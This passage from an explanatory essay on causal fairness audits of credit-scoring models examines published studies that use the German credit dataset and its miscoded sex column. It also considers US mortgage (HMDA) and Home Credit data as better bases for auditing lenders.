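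This matters for the main proposal, which is that institutions publish a graph before using a model and sign each decision together with a digital fingerprint of that graph, so that nobody can change it afterwards. This would stop a lender from waiting for a complaint and then choosing a graph that clears it. But a lender that published a graph without the direct arrow at the start would pass every later audit. How the routes are classified matters as much. In a version where sex affected only debt and credit score, which the graph permits, the model approved 32.1% of men and 25.5% of women, and the harm rate was zero.

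### Loan terms as the bank's decision

Everyone in the German file got a loan, but not on the same terms. Majumdar, Kanubala and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination*, therefore treat the amount, the duration and the instalment rate as decisions of the bank, and ask whether sex influenced them. Their graph has these routes, along with direct arrows from sex and from the borrower's characteristics to repayment:

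sex → borrower's characteristics → loan terms → repayment

sex → loan terms → repayment

One published audit trains a neural network to convert each borrower's record into a set of individual deviations and back. Changing the borrower's sex before converting back gives the loan terms the borrower would have received. The audit then changes only those terms and checks whether the predicted repayment changes.

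| Change | Duration | Amount (Deutsche Marks) | Bad loans that become good | Good loans that become bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women get the terms they would have had as men | +1.15 months | +272 | 4.25% | 2.70% |
| Same, direct effect only | +0.42 months | +133 | 4.25% | 1.35% |
| Men get the terms they would have had as women | −0.87 months | −238 | 12.33% | 0.97% |
| Same, direct effect only | −0.58 months | −190 | 12.33% | 0.48% |

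The changes in duration and amount are medians, and the instalment rate hardly changed. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the bank was more cautious with women, and that the apparently generous terms for men hurt the men by making them more likely to default.

The percentages need converting before they can be compared with a gap in repayment rates, because one column is a share of the bad loans and the other a share of the good ones. Under the usual coding, 27.7% of men's loans are bad. Giving men women's loan terms would turn 12.33% of these loans good and 0.97% of men's good loans bad, which raises men's repayment rate by about 2.7 points. Giving women men's terms would lower women's repayment rate by about 0.3 points. These are effects of loan terms on repayment, not total effects of sex.

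The loan amount may not have been the bank's decision. Bothmann and colleagues describe it as the amount the customer applied for, and Chiappa and Gillam treat it as a route that needs no correction. The file does not record what borrowers asked for. If the bank granted most requests in full, the 272 marks reflect customers' plans more than the bank's caution.

Estimating the effect of the loan terms on repayment also requires that the file contain everything that influenced both. Clerks in the 1970s met their customers, and a clerk who distrusted someone could offer a smaller or shorter loan. Small loans would then go to riskier people, and the model would underestimate how much a smaller loan helps. Other unrecorded factors could bias the estimate the other way. The file does not give the real loan amounts, so the figures in marks are unreliable. This also affects the paper's estimates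 of the bank's losses and the borrowers' interest, which assume in addition that everyone paid 10%.

The most striking result, 12.33% of men with bad loans, probably reflects only two or three borrowers. An extended version of the same paper (2025) describes a test set of one tenth of the file, which would contain about 19 such men. The extended version reports the share as 8.0%.

The wrong codes could produce the whole difference in loan terms. Of the 690 borrowers usually labelled men, 548 are married or widowed men, while the group labelled women includes all the single men. Married men may have borrowed more than single people to furnish a home. If so, the comparison partly measures marital status. The extended version also describes combining "male single" with "male divorced/separated", and combining the two corresponding female categories, as Gupta and colleagues do. Neither description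 mentions the old table's category of married or widowed men, which contains the 92 borrowers known to be women.

Majumdar and colleagues consider their findings more credible because they agree with those of an earlier study. Kanubala, Valera and Gupta (2024), in *Fairness Beyond Binary Decisions*, used linear equations and found that treating men as women would shorten their loans by 9%, reduce the amounts by 16% and raise the odds of repayment by 10%. For men who repay 72.3% of the time, this would raise the repayment rate by about 2 percentage points. The agreement shows that the result does not depend on the later study's neural network. It does not test the causal graph or the sex column, because both studies use the same ones and share three authors.

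### The audits side by side

| Study | Graph | Effect | Outcome | Result | What the coding error does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiappa and Gillam | Sex and age act through finances, through loan terms and directly | Direct effect and effect through finances, both removed | Predicted repayment | 76% accuracy with or without the removal | Removes an influence of mixed groups, so the cost of removing a real effect of sex is unknown |
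| Bothmann and colleagues | Same, with only savings and loan amount as mediators | All effects of sex, removed | Predicted repayment | Chances rise by up to 20 points for young "women" | May list unmarried young men as the worst-treated women |
| Álvarez | Chiappa's graph, with and without the direct arrow | Total effect on approvals | Decision of a simulated lender | +45.0 or −9.7 points (+15.0 or −3.7 with individual differences kept) | The coefficient of 0.383 may be too large, too small or of the wrong sign |
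| Kareem and Çeliktaş | Direct arrow assumed | Share of decisions that change along that arrow | Decision of a trained model | 20.4% change; observed gap 8.7 points | The changes follow a label that mixes the sexes |
| Kanubala and colleagues | Characteristics influence loan terms, and terms influence repayment; linear | Total effect on loan terms, then the terms' effect on repayment | Loan terms and repayment | Women treated as men get 20% more credit for 10% longer | Compares mostly married men with a group that includes single men |
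| Majumdar and colleagues | Same, with flexible equations | Total and direct effects on loan terms, then the terms' effect on repayment | Loan terms and repayment | Women treated as men get 272 marks more for 1.15 months longer | Same |

The results cannot be averaged or ranked because the audits address different questions. Only Álvarez's approval figures have the form of a total effect on a decision, and the lenders are imaginary. The causal graph is the only basis for treating the 7.5-point gap in repayment as the total effect of sex, and the size of that gap with correct labels is unknown.

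Better labels would not make any of these results apply to the bank's applicants, since the file contains only accepted borrowers.

### What the file is still good for

The German data remain convenient for testing software because they are small and public, and many published results exist to reproduce. A programmer can check that new code returns a gap of 7.5 points and an odds ratio of 1.42 for the usual groups. The groups should be labeled "code 2" and "all other codes" in such a test, so that nobody quotes the output as a finding about women.

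Nobody knows the true causal effect in these data, so reproducing a known gap does not show that a causal estimate is right. Simulated records provide a better test because the programmer sets the effect in advance. Bothmann and colleagues, Majumdar and colleagues, and Kareem and Çeliktaş all use simulations this way. Kareem and Çeliktaş also delete arrows from the audit's graph, which is especially useful because it shows which mistakes the method cannot detect.

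The file is also useful for teaching. Students can find the reversed code for foreign workers by counting the records in each category, see a gap shrink when they correct for the overrepresentation of bad loans, and learn that they can't use data on borrowers to draw conclusions about applicants.

Age is a better attribute for such exercises because the file records it correctly. Álvarez repeated the disagreement between the two officers using age, deleting the direct arrow from age to credit risk. Setting everyone's age to 43 instead of 26 changed the predicted chances by 7.4 points with the arrow and 0.2 points without it. This experiment supports the same conclusion about graphs as the one on sex but does not depend on a false label, although selection by the clerks still affects both.

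### Data for a real credit audit

US mortgage records are a much better starting point. Lenders report them under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), and they include refused as well as approved applications. They give the applicant's sex, race and ethnicity, and there are so many of them that the sampling error on an observed gap is tiny. They also record the lender's decision, which is the outcome needed for most audits of a lender.

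The public version has no credit scores, so researchers have to work around the gap. Rajamanickam took refused applicants' scores from the reasons lenders gave for refusing them, and inferred approved borrowers' scores from their interest rates. If race influences the rates lenders set, the inferred scores already contain part of the discrimination the audit is meant to detect. Race is also missing for many applications, and Rajamanickam notes that a substantial fraction of the values in the data are imputed. Even with tens of thousands of applications, the 95% interval for the direct effect of race in that study runs from 0.1 to 3.6 points. The confidential records that Bhutta and colleagues used include credit scores, but most outside auditors cannot get them.

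An auditor can also lose the main advantage of these records while preparing them. Majumdar and colleagues analysed applications from 2017 in New York and Texas. According to the extended version, they kept only loans that the bank made and offers that the applicant turned down, so their sample contains no refusals and their outcome is whether the applicant accepted the offer. They estimate that women in New York would have received $30,000 more if treated as men, of which $7,000 was a direct effect. In Texas the figures were $19,000 and $3,000. They had also removed the information about co-applicants. A couple with two incomes can borrow more than a single applicant can, so if couples tend to list the man first, part of the difference may reflect who applied alone.

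HMDA records do not show whether borrowers repaid, so for repayment Majumdar and colleagues use data that the lender Home Credit released for a 2018 Kaggle competition. After they dropped incomplete rows, 98,859 loans remained. The data give sex and age in separate columns. Like the German file, they cover only people who got a loan. They do not include interest rates or loan durations, so the researchers had to assume that every loan ran for 15 years.

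An audit of a particular lender needs that lender's own records of every application, including withdrawn ones, with the amount requested, the amount offered, the interest rate and the date of each step. The requested amounts would show whether women received smaller loans because they asked for less or because the bank offered less, which cannot be determined from the German data even with the correct codes.
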